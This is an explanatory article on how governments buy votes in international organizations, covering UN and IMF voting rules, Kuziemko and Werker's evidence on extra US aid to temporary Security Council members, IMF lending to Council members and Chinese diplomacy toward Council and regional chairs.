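# Vote-buying and side payments in international organizations

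## How votes in international organizations are bought

International organizations such as the United Nations decide many questions by a vote of member states, and governments sometimes buy one another's votes. Vote-buying means giving a voter something of value in return for a vote it would not otherwise have cast. *International Vote Buying* (Lockwood 2013) collects many reported cases. In one from 2008, Iran promised the Solomon Islands, a poor Pacific state, $200,000 for votes against Israel in the UN General Assembly.

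Both sides can gain from such a trade. The Solomon Islands have one vote, like every other member, the conflict is far from their shores, and $200,000 matters to a small treasury. Iran presumably valued the votes at more than it paid. A voter's reservation price is the smallest payment for which it would vote the buyer's way, and a sale is possible whenever the buyer values the vote at more than that. *Vote-Trading in International Institutions* (Eldar 2008) gives two reasons why the sellers are usually poor. A given payment is worth more to them, and equal voting gives small states a say on many matters they care little about. Buying votes need not be expensive, either. A great power can pay from its existing aid budget or help the seller get a loan from the World Bank or the International Monetary Fund (IMF), and such a loan is worth more to the borrower than it costs the lender's main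 shareholders.

### The decision rules

The default in international law is one state, one vote, so Andorra's vote counts as much as India's, as Lockwood puts it. In the General Assembly, which has 193 members, ordinary resolutions need a simple majority. "Important questions", including the budget and the admission of new members, need two-thirds of the members present and voting.

Under a k-of-n rule, a decision takes effect once k of the n voters approve it. Any k voters form a controlling coalition, which can pass a decision alone, and any n − k + 1 voters form a blocking coalition, which can stop one. If all 193 UN member states vote yes or no, passing a resolution by a two-thirds majority takes 129 votes and blocking it takes 65, so a buyer needs about half as many votes to block a resolution as to pass it.

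The Security Council, the UN body that can impose sanctions and authorize force, has 15 members and needs nine votes to pass a resolution. Five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can each veto any substantive decision. The General Assembly elects the other ten, the temporary members, to two-year terms, and they cannot run for immediate re-election. Even when all five permanent members vote in favour, a resolution needs votes from four of the temporary members.

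A temporary member of the Security Council has very little voting power on paper. The Shapley-Shubik index, a standard measure of voting power, is calculated by taking every order in which members could join a coalition and counting how often each member's arrival turns a losing coalition into a winning one. Kuziemko and Werker (2006), in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*, cite a calculation by Barry O'Neill that gives each permanent member 19.6 percent of the power and each temporary member less than 0.2 percent. A temporary member's vote may still be worth buying, because governments also want broad approval for what they do. Dreher, Lang and colleagues, in *Buying Votes and International Organizations*, point to evidence that a unanimous Council resolution raises public support at home for military action, which would make a vote valuable even when the resolution was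 going to pass without it.

The IMF and the World Bank weight votes by financial contribution. The United States holds nearly 17 percent of the votes at the IMF. Certain IMF decisions need 85 percent, so the United States can block them alone, although no rule explicitly gives it a veto.

States vote publicly on General Assembly resolutions, so a buyer can check whether they voted as agreed. Lockwood nevertheless finds more reports of vote-buying around UN elections, even though states elect the temporary members of the Security Council by secret ballot, which makes votes harder to check. In 2006 Japan pledged $410 million in new aid to small Pacific states at a summit that ended with their united support for its bid for a Council seat. Candidates know that some states will break their promises, so they count on fewer votes than they have been promised.

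### What changes hands

Payment takes several forms, and some of them are much easier to trace than others.

- **Bilateral aid**, from one government to another, is the most common. It can also move fast: Kuziemko and Werker note that the US administration has funds it can allocate at its own discretion, and that Congress can require the government to pay out aid within 30 days of an act's passage.
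- **Loans** from the IMF or the World Bank cost the buyer influence inside the lender, and only a share of the money.
- **Softer loan conditions** leave no extra sum to find. Conditionality is the set of policy changes a borrower must make to receive such a loan, and Dreher and colleagues cite research in which governments that the United States favoured suffered lighter punishment for breaking those conditions.
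- **Membership dues** are a small and well-aimed payment. After Australia lost an election to the Council in 1996, its UN ambassador suggested that someone had paid the arrears of other states on the understanding that they would vote a certain way.
- **Trade and migration concessions** can stand in for money. French newspapers reported that the United States offered Mexico both in 2003, when it wanted Mexico's vote on Iraq.
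- **Jobs and cash** go to people: a post for a delegate or a minister's ally, or money for the official who casts the vote.

### Bribes, compensation, trades and threats

Whether buying a vote is legal depends almost entirely on who receives the money. Paying an ambassador is bribery, because the ambassador is selling something that belongs to the state, but a payment into the state's treasury breaks no general rule of international law. Lockwood found that the UN Charter and the rules of procedure do not mention vote-buying, and that the UN Convention against Corruption addresses individuals rather than states. The International Court of Justice has held that good faith creates no obligation where none would otherwise exist. No prominent international court has ruled on vote-buying itself.

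Scholars also disagree about whether states should sell their votes. Alexander Gillespie, another legal scholar, calls the practice corruption and wants a ban. Eldar answers that it depends on the decision. In trade talks, each government is supposed to pursue its own interest, and a sale lets those who care most about an outcome pay those who care least. Security Council members have a duty to weigh the common good, so buying their votes can do harm, but it can also do good if the buyer pays a selfish minority to stop blocking a useful decision. Lockwood objects that this argument assumes someone knows before the vote which outcome is good, and that it ignores fairness and the legitimacy of the institution. Her objection seems right, but it does not by itself show that a ban would be better.

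Three practices related to vote-buying need separate names. A vote trade, or logrolling, exchanges one vote for another, either in the same organization or in a different one. In a threat, a powerful state says it will withdraw a benefit unless the voter complies. Eldar counts this as vote-buying too, with the continued benefit as what the voter gets in return. It is better to separate threats from promises when studying the evidence, because a successful promise shows up as extra aid, whereas a successful threat leaves aid unchanged. Compensation makes up for a loss that the decision itself imposes on a party.

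"Side payment" is a broader term than "vote-buying" and covers any transfer outside the decision itself that makes a party willing to accept that decision. The payment can be open and legitimate, or a bribe.

### An open side payment: the Montreal Protocol's fund

The Montreal Protocol is the treaty that phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Poor countries had less money to spend on compliance, so the parties agreed to pay for it. Under *Decision II/8*, published by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), a Multilateral Fund would meet "all agreed incremental costs" of developing countries from January 1991, meaning the extra cost of obeying the treaty's controls. The richer parties would finance the fund on the scale the UN uses for its own dues. UNEP's *Annex IV* set the initial sum at $160 million, with up to $80 million more as further countries joined.

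Payers and recipients share control of the fund. If consensus fails, a decision needs two-thirds of the parties voting, including a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the other parties. The terms of reference that UNEP publishes for the fund's Executive Committee give each group seven seats.

The sums follow published rules. UNEP's *Report of the Executive Committee of the Multilateral Fund* (2025) lists the costs that qualify under the current phase-down of hydrofluorocarbons, a family of gases used in cooling. These costs include profit lost when a plant closes, compensation for displaced workers and converting factories. For larger makers of domestic refrigerators, the threshold is $13.76 per kilogram of gas. A country whose repair trade uses less than 15 tonnes of these gases a year can get $135,000 towards its first 10 percent cut.

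Even the bargaining over funding is public. In November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million for 2027–2029, including $335 million carried over, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda*. Funding for the previous three years was $965 million, and estimates of the need for 2027–2029 ranged from $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026).

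Money paid under the treaty helps to buy assent, since a poor country has less reason to join without it. But the amount depends on the recipient's cost of compliance, and the funding rules set no conditions on how a country votes. Lockwood sees payments that governments make outside the treaty as more like vote-buying.

### Why purchases are hard to prove

In early 2003 the United States sought nine votes in the UN Security Council for a resolution that would have cleared the way for the invasion of Iraq. Angola was one of the undecided members. A US official told the *Wall Street Journal* that the Angolans had "a shopping list". Angola's ambassador replied that his country had long been asking for help to rebuild after its own war, and that nobody was tying the request to Iraq, "but it is all happening at the same time." The White House denied offering any quid pro quo. The resolution never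 came to a vote.

Even a completed vote would not have settled the matter because, as Kuziemko and Werker point out, nobody can observe how a country would have voted without the money. Governments that propose a resolution also tend to know the count beforehand, which may be why most Council resolutions pass unanimously and few fail. *Foreign aid and voting in international organizations* identifies another difficulty: in most organizations the agenda keeps changing, and the coalitions of donors change with it. It studies the International Whaling Commission because two fixed blocs of donors had opposed each other there over a single issue for three decades.

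Kuziemko and Werker studied the aid paid to countries that join the UN Security Council. If aid to a country rises when it joins, donors may be buying its votes. But the seat may also have given the country a platform from which to draw attention to its needs. Or the country may be gaining influence internationally, and its growing connections may bring it both the seat and the aid.

Separating these explanations starts with panel data, a table with one row for each country in each year. Kuziemko and Werker's table for US aid covers developing countries from 1946 to 2001 and has 5,425 rows. Simply comparing aid in rows with and without a Council seat would be misleading. For example, a large country might get $100 million in an ordinary year and $110 million when it sits on the Council, which it does often, while a small country gets $5 million and never sits. Most of the gap between the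 two countries would then look like an effect of the seat, although the seat adds only a tenth to the large country's aid.

Country fixed effects remove this error by comparing each country with itself. The statistical model gives every country its own baseline, and only departures from that baseline count. Leaving out the constant and some regional time trends, Kuziemko and Werker's equation is

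$$\ln(\text{Aid}_{it}) = \beta\,\text{Member}_{it} + \gamma X_{it} + \eta_t + \mu_i + \varepsilon_{it}$$

Here $i$ is the country and $t$ the year. $\text{Member}_{it}$ is 1 in years when the country sits on the Council and 0 otherwise, so $\beta$ measures how much the seat adds. $\mu_i$ is the country's baseline, and $\eta_t$ is a term for each year that accounts for changes affecting all countries, such as a general cut in aid. $X_{it}$ holds other things that vary over time, such as war or income, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is the variation the model does not explain. Adding the baselines, year terms and regional trends reduced the estimate of $\beta$ for US aid by more than two-thirds.

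Fixed effects cannot control for changes in a country over the period, and the rising-country explanation is about such a change. More evidence has to come from the pattern of the payments.

| | Donors are buying votes | The seat draws attention to needs | The country is rising |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Timing** | Aid rises at election and falls when the term ends | Aid rises with the seat and stays up for a while | Aid climbs before the election and stays up |
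| **Importance of the year** | More aid when the Council has much to decide | More aid only if busy years also bring more attention | No difference |
| **Who pays** | Governments that want the votes, and agencies they influence | Donors in general | Donors in general |
| **How the recipient voted** | Extra aid for those who vote the buyer's way | No difference | No difference |

The timing of aid is evidence mostly against the rising-country explanation, because a country's standing changes slowly, while a Council term ends on a fixed date and the rules forbid immediate re-election. It is weaker evidence against the attention explanation, because donors might forget a country as soon as its seat passes to another.

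Differences in importance between years provide a similar test. Countries begin campaigning for a seat years ahead and cannot know whether their term will fall in a quiet period or a crisis. Kuziemko and Werker ranked years by the number of *New York Times* articles that mentioned both the United Nations and the Security Council. If the extra aid comes only in busy years, a steady rise in a country's standing is a poor explanation. Attention could still explain the pattern, since heavy press coverage of the Council may also make donors notice its members. Kuziemko and Werker also used a list of major crises instead of the article count, but this does not rule out attention, because crises attract it too.

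Comparing donors that should respond equally to need can help show who pays for votes. Every executive director of UNICEF, the UN children's agency, from 1947 to the time of the study was American, while the United States had much less influence over the World Food Programme. If a hungry country became more visible, its aid from the World Food Programme should rise at least as much as its aid from UNICEF. A rise in UNICEF aid alone would suggest US influence.

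How the recipient voted is the most direct evidence against the attention explanation, because a state that votes against the United States is just as visible as one that votes with it. Dreher and colleagues collected 36,550 individual votes from seven decades of the Council and found the extra US aid and IMF lending only among members that voted with the United States. They caution that because states choose how to vote, those that agreed with Washington may differ from the others in ways that would have brought them money anyway. Yearly figures also don't show whether the vote or the payment came first, so they can't distinguish a bribe from a reward.

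Payments meant to win goodwill are even harder to tell apart from payments for particular votes, because a government would pay much the same states in much the same years for either purpose. One possible explanation listed in Game Theory 101's *Bribery on the Security Council*, a short teaching page, is that the United States is paying to be liked, in the hope that members will then support it.

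## Aid to temporary members of the UN Security Council

A Security Council resolution needs nine votes, so a government with the support of all five permanent members still needs four of the ten temporary members. It needs more if a permanent member abstains, which does not count as a veto. If China and Russia both abstain, for example, the sponsor needs six temporary members. Any seven temporary members can block a resolution by withholding their votes, even if all five permanent members support it.

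### Whether a vote without a veto is worth buying

The Shapley-Shubik index gives each temporary member less than 0.2 percent of the voting power, which suggests that nobody should pay much for one. That number follows from the voting rule. Suppose the members join a coalition one at a time, in random order. A temporary member completes a winning coalition only if it arrives ninth, after all five permanent members and exactly three of the other nine temporary members. There are 84 ways to choose those three, 8! orders for the members who come before and 6! for those who come after, so the share of orders in which this happens is

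$$\frac{84 \times 8! \times 6!}{15!} \approx 0.0019$$

The ten temporary members together have 1.9 percent of the power, and the five permanent members share the rest.

But this calculation treats every order as equally likely, while a government looking for votes usually knows a good deal about what the members want. In March 2003 most of the Council had made its position on Iraq clear, and the United States needed five of the remaining six votes, according to an Associated Press report that Kuziemko and Werker quote in a 2004 draft of their study. The six were Angola, Cameroon, Chile, Guinea, Mexico and Pakistan. Vetoes aside, each would have completed the majority in one-sixth of the possible orders, or 17 percent. That is nearly as high as the index value for a permanent member, so the index is a poor guide to what a vote is worth when the count is close.

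Security Council votes are usually unanimous, and no single temporary member is pivotal in a unanimous vote. A buyer in these votes would be paying for the legitimacy that comes from broad approval. Vreeland and Dreher (2014) treat this legitimacy as the main thing the great powers buy.

A broader objection is that Council votes merely reflect the balance of power and have no effect. Kuziemko and Werker reply that governments would not pay for worthless votes, but this argument holds only if the extra aid is payment for votes.

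### US aid in quiet and busy years

Kuziemko and Werker totaled US economic and military aid, both loans and grants, to each developing country in each year from 1946 to 2001. In about 6 percent of their observations, the country sat on the Council. Without adjustments for differences between countries and between years, members appear to receive more than four times as much aid as non-members, which Kuziemko and Werker call implausible. With both adjustments, the estimate is 0.466 log points, or 59 percent more aid ($e^{0.466} - 1 = 0.59$).

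This average is less certain than its frequent citation suggests. It is significant only at the 10 percent level, meaning that if a seat had no effect, chance alone would produce an estimate at least this far from zero between 5 and 10 percent of the time. The standard error is 0.239, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about zero to 155 percent.

The estimates look quite different once the years are split into three groups by how often the *New York Times* mentioned the Council.

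| Press coverage of the Council | Log points | Standard error | Change in US aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | −0.086 | 0.436 | −8% |
| Medium | 0.432 | 0.282 | +54% |
| High | 0.990 | 0.440 | +169% |

Only the estimate for the busiest years is statistically significant. Members that served in quiet years received about what they would have received anyway.

Kuziemko and Werker then checked whether a few unusual cases produced this pattern. Leaving out 1990 and 1991, the years of Iraq's invasion of Kuwait and the Gulf War, lowers the busy-year estimate to about 133 percent. Leaving out countries that never served on the council barely changes it. Controlling for income per person lowers it to about 110 percent, though this also removes more than a quarter of the observations. The result also holds when important years are identified by a list of major crises, such as Suez and the Cuban missile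 crisis, instead of by the article count. When they are identified by the start of a large war between states, the estimates keep their signs but are not always statistically significant.

It is also unclear how well the result applies to today's Council. Of the 23 years in the busiest group, 14 fell before 1965. The Council then had only six elected seats (Uzonyi 2025, *Foreign aid provision and election to the United Nations Security Council*), so there were fewer votes to buy, and the Cold War dominated US aid policy. The Gulf War years, for which newspapers reported open bargaining, are the best evidence that the pattern outlasted that period.

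### Before, during and after the term

Kuziemko and Werker also estimated the effect separately for each year around a country's term. The table shows their estimates converted into percentages of the country's normal aid.

| Year | US aid | UN aid |
|---|---|---|
| Year before election | −4% | 0% |
| Year of election | +52% | +7% |
| First year on the Council | +55% | +10% |
| Second year on the Council | +104% | +19% |
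| First year after the term | +22% | +13% |
| Second year after the term | +16% | +4% |

The estimates for US aid are statistically significant in the election year, though only at the 10 percent level, and in the second year of service. For UN aid, only the second-year estimate is significant. Because the single-year estimates are noisy, grouping the years gives a better test. US aid was about 73 percent above normal across the election year and the term, compared with about 5 percent above normal in the three years on either side, a difference significant at the 1 percent level.

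The fall in aid after the term is hard to explain by a country's growing importance. The rise in the election year is more puzzling, because most of that year passed before the General Assembly voted, about three months before the term began. But donors often know the result in advance, because regional groups usually agree on a candidate for each of their seats. Uzonyi reports that only about 24 percent of elections are contested. The US figures also record money when the government commits it, not when it pays it out. A donor could therefore have been buying goodwill before the country's first vote on the Council. If so, it was not paying for support on a particular resolution, since nobody yet knew what the Council would have to decide.

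These averages include aid cuts as well as increases. The United States cut aid to Yemen, for example, after Yemen voted against the Gulf War resolution. Such cuts lower the averages, so rewards to cooperative members may have been larger than the averages indicate.

### UN aid and UNICEF

From 1960 to 2001, countries received an average of 8 percent more aid from UN agencies while they held a temporary seat on the Security Council, but this estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. In years when the council was busy, the increase was 53 percent and statistically significant.

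A Council seat gives a country no say over the budgets of UN aid agencies, but Kuziemko and Werker considered two ways it might still bring in money from them. Many states might be trading favours, with each using its influence in some agency to help a Council member that had helped it. Or the United States might be using the agencies it influences most to send money to Council members. Kuziemko and Werker tested these explanations by looking at the five largest agencies separately.

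Aid from UNICEF, the children's agency that Americans had always led, rises by 63 percent in busy years, the only statistically significant increase. Aid from the UN Development Programme, which Americans ran until 2000, rises by about 25 percent, but this could be due to chance. The estimate for the World Food Programme is negative. Kuziemko and Werker conclude that US influence explains the UN result better than a general trade in favours.

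That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The standard error for the World Food Programme is 0.51 log points, so a large increase there is also possible, and the difference between the two agencies is probably not statistically significant. The dollar amounts don't match well either. UNICEF gave the average country about $2 million a year, so a 63 percent increase is about $1.2 million, whereas Kuziemko and Werker estimate that all UN aid rose by $8 million in busy years. The estimates for all five agencies, applied to their average budgets, imply an increase of only about $2 million. UNICEF may have been one channel for US influence, but it cannot have supplied most of the $8 million.

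### What a seat is worth in dollars

US aid in the data averaged $26.45 million per country per year, in 1996 dollars. A 59 percent increase is therefore about $16 million a year, and a 170 percent increase is about $45 million. The estimates for the election year and both years of service add up to about $56 million. US consumer prices have roughly doubled since 1996, so these sums would be about twice as large in today's dollars.

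A few countries received very large amounts of aid, which pulls the mean up to $26 million. The standard deviation is $127 million, almost five times the mean. Most countries started well below the mean, and a percentage estimated across all countries does not apply equally to each of them. For a country that normally gets $2 million, a 59 percent increase is $1.2 million.

How Kuziemko and Werker treated years without aid matters even more. Zero has no logarithm, so they entered $1 for each of these years, which make up about 16 percent of the rows in their version with political controls. The smallest positive amount in the data is about $13,000. On a logarithmic scale, going from $1 to $13,000 is a rise of 9.5 points, while going from $10 million to $20 million is a rise of only 0.7. A few countries that received a first small grant when they joined the Council could therefore have a large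 effect on the estimate.

Kuziemko and Werker tested other ways of handling these years, again with their political controls. The choice makes a large difference:

| Treatment of years without aid | Quiet years | Medium years | Busy years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter $1 | +3% | +61% | +170% |
| Enter about $22,000 | −28% | +32% | +86% |
| Estimate a separate effect for having no aid | −38% | +22% | +58% |
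| Leave them out | −41% | +33% | +40% |

"How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?" calls its result robust because the estimated increase in aid in busy years stays positive and statistically significant in every check. But the size of the increase is not robust, since it falls from 170 percent to 40 percent when years without aid are left out. That is a drop from $45 million to about $11 million if both percentages are applied to the same average amount of aid.

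The last row also shows a significant fall in quiet years, which vote-buying does not predict. The simple average of its three estimates, in log points, is close to zero. So the well-known 59 percent seems to depend heavily on countries that moved between receiving no aid and receiving some. Those moves may be real payments, since starting an aid programme is one way to reward a government, but a dollar figure based on them is not very reliable. The gap between quiet and busy years is much more robust and appears in every row.

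A reasonable estimate from this study is that a temporary member gained between $11 million and $45 million a year, in 1996 dollars, from the United States when the Council was busy. That sum covers a whole year of votes and other cooperation. The United States may have paid more than it needed to, since the member might have accepted less or voted the same way for nothing.

### How countries win seats

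A candidate for the Council usually needs the backing of its regional group and always needs two-thirds of the votes in the General Assembly, so membership is not random. By 2001 Japan and Brazil had each served for 16 years, while Paraguay had served for two and Laos had never served. The country baselines remove lasting differences of this kind, but a donor could still bias the results by helping its clients win seats and then continuing to pay them. Uzonyi reports that earlier researchers found little sign that aid from the permanent members helps a country get elected.

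Giving aid does seem to help candidates win a seat. Uzonyi studied elections from 1960 to 2022 and found that countries that gave more aid were more likely to be elected, after allowing for wealth, population and democracy. The effect is modest. A donor country in the data had about a 5.4 percent chance of election in an average year, and doubling its aid corresponds to a chance of roughly 6.3 percent.

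Uzonyi suggests two reasons why giving aid may help a country win a seat. Aid may give the donor a reputation as a good international citizen, which could win over even states that received none. It may also leave recipients feeling that they owe the donor a favour. When the Netherlands campaigned for a seat in 1998, its diplomats handed out laminated cards showing how much aid their country gave, and they courted the states that received a lot of it. They advertised the aid openly, and the Netherlands would probably have given most of it anyway.

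A better sign of vote-buying would be aid that rises during the campaign itself. Reinsberg (2019), in *Do Countries Use Foreign Aid to Buy Geopolitical Influence?*, looked for such increases in direct aid and in earmarked contributions, which donors give to an international organization for a specific purpose. The study found increases for some types of aid and in some circumstances. More experienced donors tended to increase their direct aid, while their earmarked contributions tended to decline. This suggests that some countries use aid in their campaigns, but not that every candidate does or that the aid decides who wins.

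### Which donors pay, and which members benefit most

Other governments have less to gain than the United States if they rarely take the lead on resolutions, and the evidence about them is mixed. In their 2004 draft, Kuziemko and Werker found a pattern in German aid much like the American one, but nothing similar in aid from France, Britain or Japan. Vreeland and Dreher, with more data, include Japan with the United States and Germany among the countries that reward Council members, both through direct aid and through the IMF and the World Bank. The finding for the United States has held up best. Fumiko Tamura and Takuma Kunieda extended Kuziemko and Werker's work in 2005 and reached the same conclusion with a different statistical model. The data on votes that Dreher and colleagues collected later also supported it.

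In their 2004 draft, Kuziemko and Werker also examined which members gained most. A buyer wants the cheapest set of votes that will pass its resolution. Small countries should be cheap because a given sum is worth more per person, and dictatorships because their rulers do not answer to voters. Buyers approach cheap countries more often but pay them less each time, so these countries' total income from a seat could be higher or lower than that of other members. Kuziemko and Werker found the largest increases in aid among small and undemocratic countries, which suggests that frequent sales outweighed low prices. They left this comparison out of the published article, so it deserves less weight than their main results.

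### What membership does to the recipients

Aid that follows votes instead of need may do less good than other aid, or even cause harm. The political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Alastair Smith argued that it causes harm in *The Pernicious Consequences of UN Security Council Membership* (2010). They found that after countries were elected to the Council, they had slower economic growth, less democracy and a less free press than similar countries that did not serve. The damage was worst in countries that were already undemocratic.

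Their explanation comes from selectorate theory, which holds that leaders stay in power by rewarding the people whose support they need. A dictator needs the support of only a small group. Money from abroad lets him pay that group without taxing a productive economy, so he can neglect growth and suppress critics. A Council seat brings such money quickly and with few conditions on its use.

In *Misplaced Blame* (2013), Omar Bashir and Darren Lim challenged the claim that aid causes the harm associated with Council membership. If it did, members should fare no worse than non-members that received similar amounts of aid. Members still fared worse, so Bashir and Lim concluded that the results could not be blamed on aid. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith replied that donors also pay with loans. A government could therefore be paid for its vote without receiving extra aid, and controlling for aid would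 not remove the effect of those payments.

The reply is fair, since loans are a common form of payment. But it makes the theory harder to test, because a critic would have to measure every possible favour before ruling payments out. Bashir and Lim do show that harm to members is not by itself evidence that aid caused the harm. Membership could affect a country in other ways, for example if foreign governments that want its vote stop criticizing its treatment of opponents.

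The dispute also matters for the price of a vote, because a ruler who can spend the payment on his own supporters may sell his country's vote for a sum too small to make a difference to the country as a whole. The 2004 finding on dictatorships is consistent with this, although neither side measured what individual leaders received.

### Whether China pays

Chen (2025), in *Strategies of a Rising Power*, found no statistically significant evidence that China, now one of the largest lenders to developing countries, copies the American practice of increasing aid to temporary members of the Council. The study used records of Chinese grants and loans from 2000 to 2017. The result held for aid in general, for money from government agencies, and in each region that Chen examined.

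The estimates are too uncertain to support Chen's description of them as a precise null result. Chen estimates that a seat increases the money Chinese government agencies send directly to other governments by 0.56 log points, or 75 percent, which is larger than the average increase that Kuziemko and Werker found for the United States. The standard error is 0.45, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of about 28 percent to more than a quadrupling. These results are compatible both with China paying nothing for Council votes and with China paying at the American rate. Chen also cites two studies that found more Chinese aid or investment for members and one that found less.

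There is still a good reason to expect China to pay less. It proposes few resolutions and has become more willing to use its veto, as Chen points out, so it has little need to buy support or opposition.

China does appear to pay for influence elsewhere. Countries take turns chairing the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), and the chair has considerable control over the agenda. Chen found that governments received about seven times more from Chinese government agencies in years when they held the chair, an increase of roughly $90 million on an average of $12 million. In July 2012 Cambodia, as chair of ASEAN, blocked a joint statement because it criticized China's conduct in the South China Sea. Two months later China pledged more than $500 million in loans and grants and thanked Cambodia for helping, as chair, to maintain good cooperation between China and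 ASEAN. The decision, the payment and the thanks are all public, although Cambodia might have blocked the statement anyway.

China also courts Council members in ways that do not appear in aid statistics. Wang found in *Leader Visits and UN Security Council Membership* that Chinese leaders travelling in Africa between 2000 and 2018 were three times more likely to visit a country on the Council than one that was not. According to *Leader visits and UN Security Council* (2022), a blog's summary of the paper, scholars have studied China with tools designed for the United States, such as aid data, and Wang calls for measures better suited to China. In July 2026 China held a seminar on Council affairs for diplomats from the five countries due to join in 2027: Austria, Kyrgyzstan, Portugal, Trinidad and Tobago, and Zimbabwe. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported in *Assistant Foreign Minister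 Cai Wei Meets with Representatives of the Seminar* (2026) that an assistant foreign minister met them and congratulated them on their election. Such hospitality is ordinary diplomacy and can build goodwill without a payment for any vote.

### After the US aid cuts of 2025

In 2025 the United States cancelled most of its foreign aid programmes and closed USAID, the agency that ran many of them. It is not known whether temporary Council members still receive extra US aid. Kuziemko and Werker's data end in 2001, and only ten countries hold temporary seats at a time, some of them too rich to receive aid. Researchers will need data on several groups of new members to separate the effect of a seat from the effects of the cuts.

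The cuts could change the form of payment without ending it. When most countries are losing aid, the United States can reward a Council member by sparing its programmes. The member would receive no new money but would do better than other countries that year. In Kuziemko and Werker's equation, that difference would count as an effect of the seat, because the year terms remove only the general fall in aid. Researchers would also have to look at military aid, because Kuziemko and Werker's measure includes it and the government can cut military and other aid separately.

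A smaller aid budget also makes other kinds of payment more attractive, and the United States still has its votes at the IMF and the World Bank.

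## Votes and money at the IMF and World Bank

The IMF lends to governments running short of foreign currency, and the World Bank lends mainly for development. The United States is the largest shareholder in both. If it can steer their lending, it can reward a member of the Security Council without asking Congress for more aid.

### How a large shareholder influences lending

The IMF works somewhat like a credit union. Its members keep reserves there, and a member in difficulty can borrow from the pool. IMF staff negotiate a programme with the borrowing government, which promises to change its economic policies, for example by cutting its budget deficit, in return for a loan paid in instalments. The Executive Board, whose directors represent the member states, makes the final decision on the loan's size and conditions.

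The United States can neither pass nor block a loan alone, because lending decisions at both institutions need only a simple majority. But the boards usually decide by consensus, on proposals from management. *Bilateral or Multilateral?*, the final version of the study of Council votes by Dreher, Lang and colleagues, points out that managers shape these proposals in advance to avoid US opposition. US officials also take part in important discussions, which is easy because both institutions are based in Washington. Congress also has leverage over the IMF because it must approve any increase in the US contribution.

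Other large shareholders on the IMF's board often share the United States' interest in lending to members of the UN Security Council. When Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland (2008) studied this lending in *Global Horse Trading*, the five largest shareholders (the United States, Japan, Germany, France and the United Kingdom) held nearly 40 percent of the votes. All five had reason to want Council members' goodwill, so they could agree on a loan without agreeing on any particular resolution.

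This influence is limited because the staff apply economic rules and a government with plenty of foreign currency doesn't need a loan. Trinidad and Tobago, for example, received no IMF loan while it sat on the Council in 1985 and 1986, which Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland attribute to its oil wealth. Another possible reason is that it voted against the United States at least eight times in 1986, according to later voting data.

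### Why a loan can be better than aid

Buying a vote with an IMF loan costs a government less than buying it with a grant of the same size. A shareholder that supplies 17 percent of the IMF's money contributes $17 million to a $100 million loan, and the borrower has to repay it. The US administration also needs Congress to fund its aid budget, but it does not need Congress to approve individual IMF loans.

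Paying out a loan in instalments gives the lenders leverage over the borrower after the first payment. In principle, later instalments depend on whether the government has carried out the agreed reforms. The board decides whether it has, so directors who dislike a government's votes at the United Nations could judge its budget more strictly. A government that expects this has a reason to keep voting the way those directors want throughout its term.

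Tanzania's first IMF programme shows how this might work. The country joined the UN Security Council in 1975 and that August signed a programme with weak conditions. Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland report in an early version of their study, *Does Membership on the UN Security Council Influence IMF Decisions?* (2006), that Tanzania voted with the United States on every resolution passed that year. In 1976 it supported three resolutions on which the United States abstained, two about South Africa and one about Indonesia's occupation of East Timor. The IMF never paid out the loan.

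An IMF spokesman told the *Washington Post* that the oil crisis largely explained the lending to Tanzania, and dismissed the evidence about such cases as "anecdotal and circumstantial." His explanation is plausible, because two other loans to Tanzania in those years came from a special IMF fund for countries hit by oil prices. The sums were also small. The August programme was worth about $10 million, while US aid to Tanzania rose from $38 million to $116 million when the country joined the Council.

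Lending through an institution also has drawbacks. The United States has to win over other shareholders, who may want something in return, and it has less control over how the borrower spends the money. Frequent favours would also damage the institution's reputation for neutrality. A direct grant is simpler if nobody in the United States objects to it.

### IMF programmes for Council members

Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland examined whether such cases are typical, using 7,146 annual observations of 197 countries from 1951 to 2004. Countries had an IMF programme in 34 percent of the years when they held a temporary seat on the UN Security Council and in 28 percent of other years. Among poorer countries the gap was more than 10 percentage points.

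The rates around the term make this gap harder to interpret.

| Year | Share of countries with an IMF programme |
|---|---|
| Four years before the term | 28% |
| Three years before | 31% |
| Two years before | 33% |
| One year before | 32% |
| First year on the Council | 35% |
| Second year on the Council | 34% |
| One year after the term | 30% |
| Two years after | 28% |

Dreher and colleagues stress that the rates before and after the term do not differ significantly from the rate in ordinary years. But most of the increase comes before the term begins, and the further rise from 32 to 35 percent when countries take their seats could easily be chance, since each group has only 236 observations. The table is therefore consistent with the explanation that rising countries gain both a programme and a seat. The fall after the term, though also small, is better evidence that the seat has an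 effect.

Comparing each country with itself over time lowers the estimated effect of a seat from 6 percentage points to 4.2, which is still statistically significant. Controlling for income, type of government and whether the country had borrowed from the IMF before raises the estimate to about 7 points, so a country with a 28 percent chance of having a programme would have about a 35 percent chance as a Council member. With the full set of economic and political controls, that chance would be about 40 percent, but missing data leave only 1,143 of the 7,146 observations, so an increase of 4 to 7 points is the safer estimate.

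Dreher and colleagues tested the result by running the analysis 175 times with different combinations of economic and political variables, and the effect was positive every time. The Council was enlarged in 1966, just as IMF programmes were becoming more common, but dropping the years before the enlargement did not change the conclusions in the 2006 version of the study. These checks rule out many accidental explanations, but they cannot control for unmeasured factors, such as a new government's wish for better relations with Washington.

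Other tests gave less support to vote-buying. If a seat brings loans because it draws attention to a country's problems, it should help all members equally. Dreher and colleagues therefore separated countries in the two Cold War alliances, NATO and the Warsaw Pact, from the rest. Alliance members would presumably vote with their bloc anyway, so nobody needed to buy their votes. The effect of a seat was statistically significant only for countries outside the alliances, which they take as evidence against the attention explanation. But the estimated effect for alliance members was twice as large, and it was not significant because it came from only 11 countries. The comparison therefore cannot show that the two groups differed.

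Council members were also no more likely to have an IMF programme in years when the Council was prominent in the news, although Kuziemko and Werker had found that members received more US aid in such years. One possible reason is that IMF programmes often run for 18 months or more, so a programme in force during a crisis may have begun before it.

### Easier conditions and more World Bank projects

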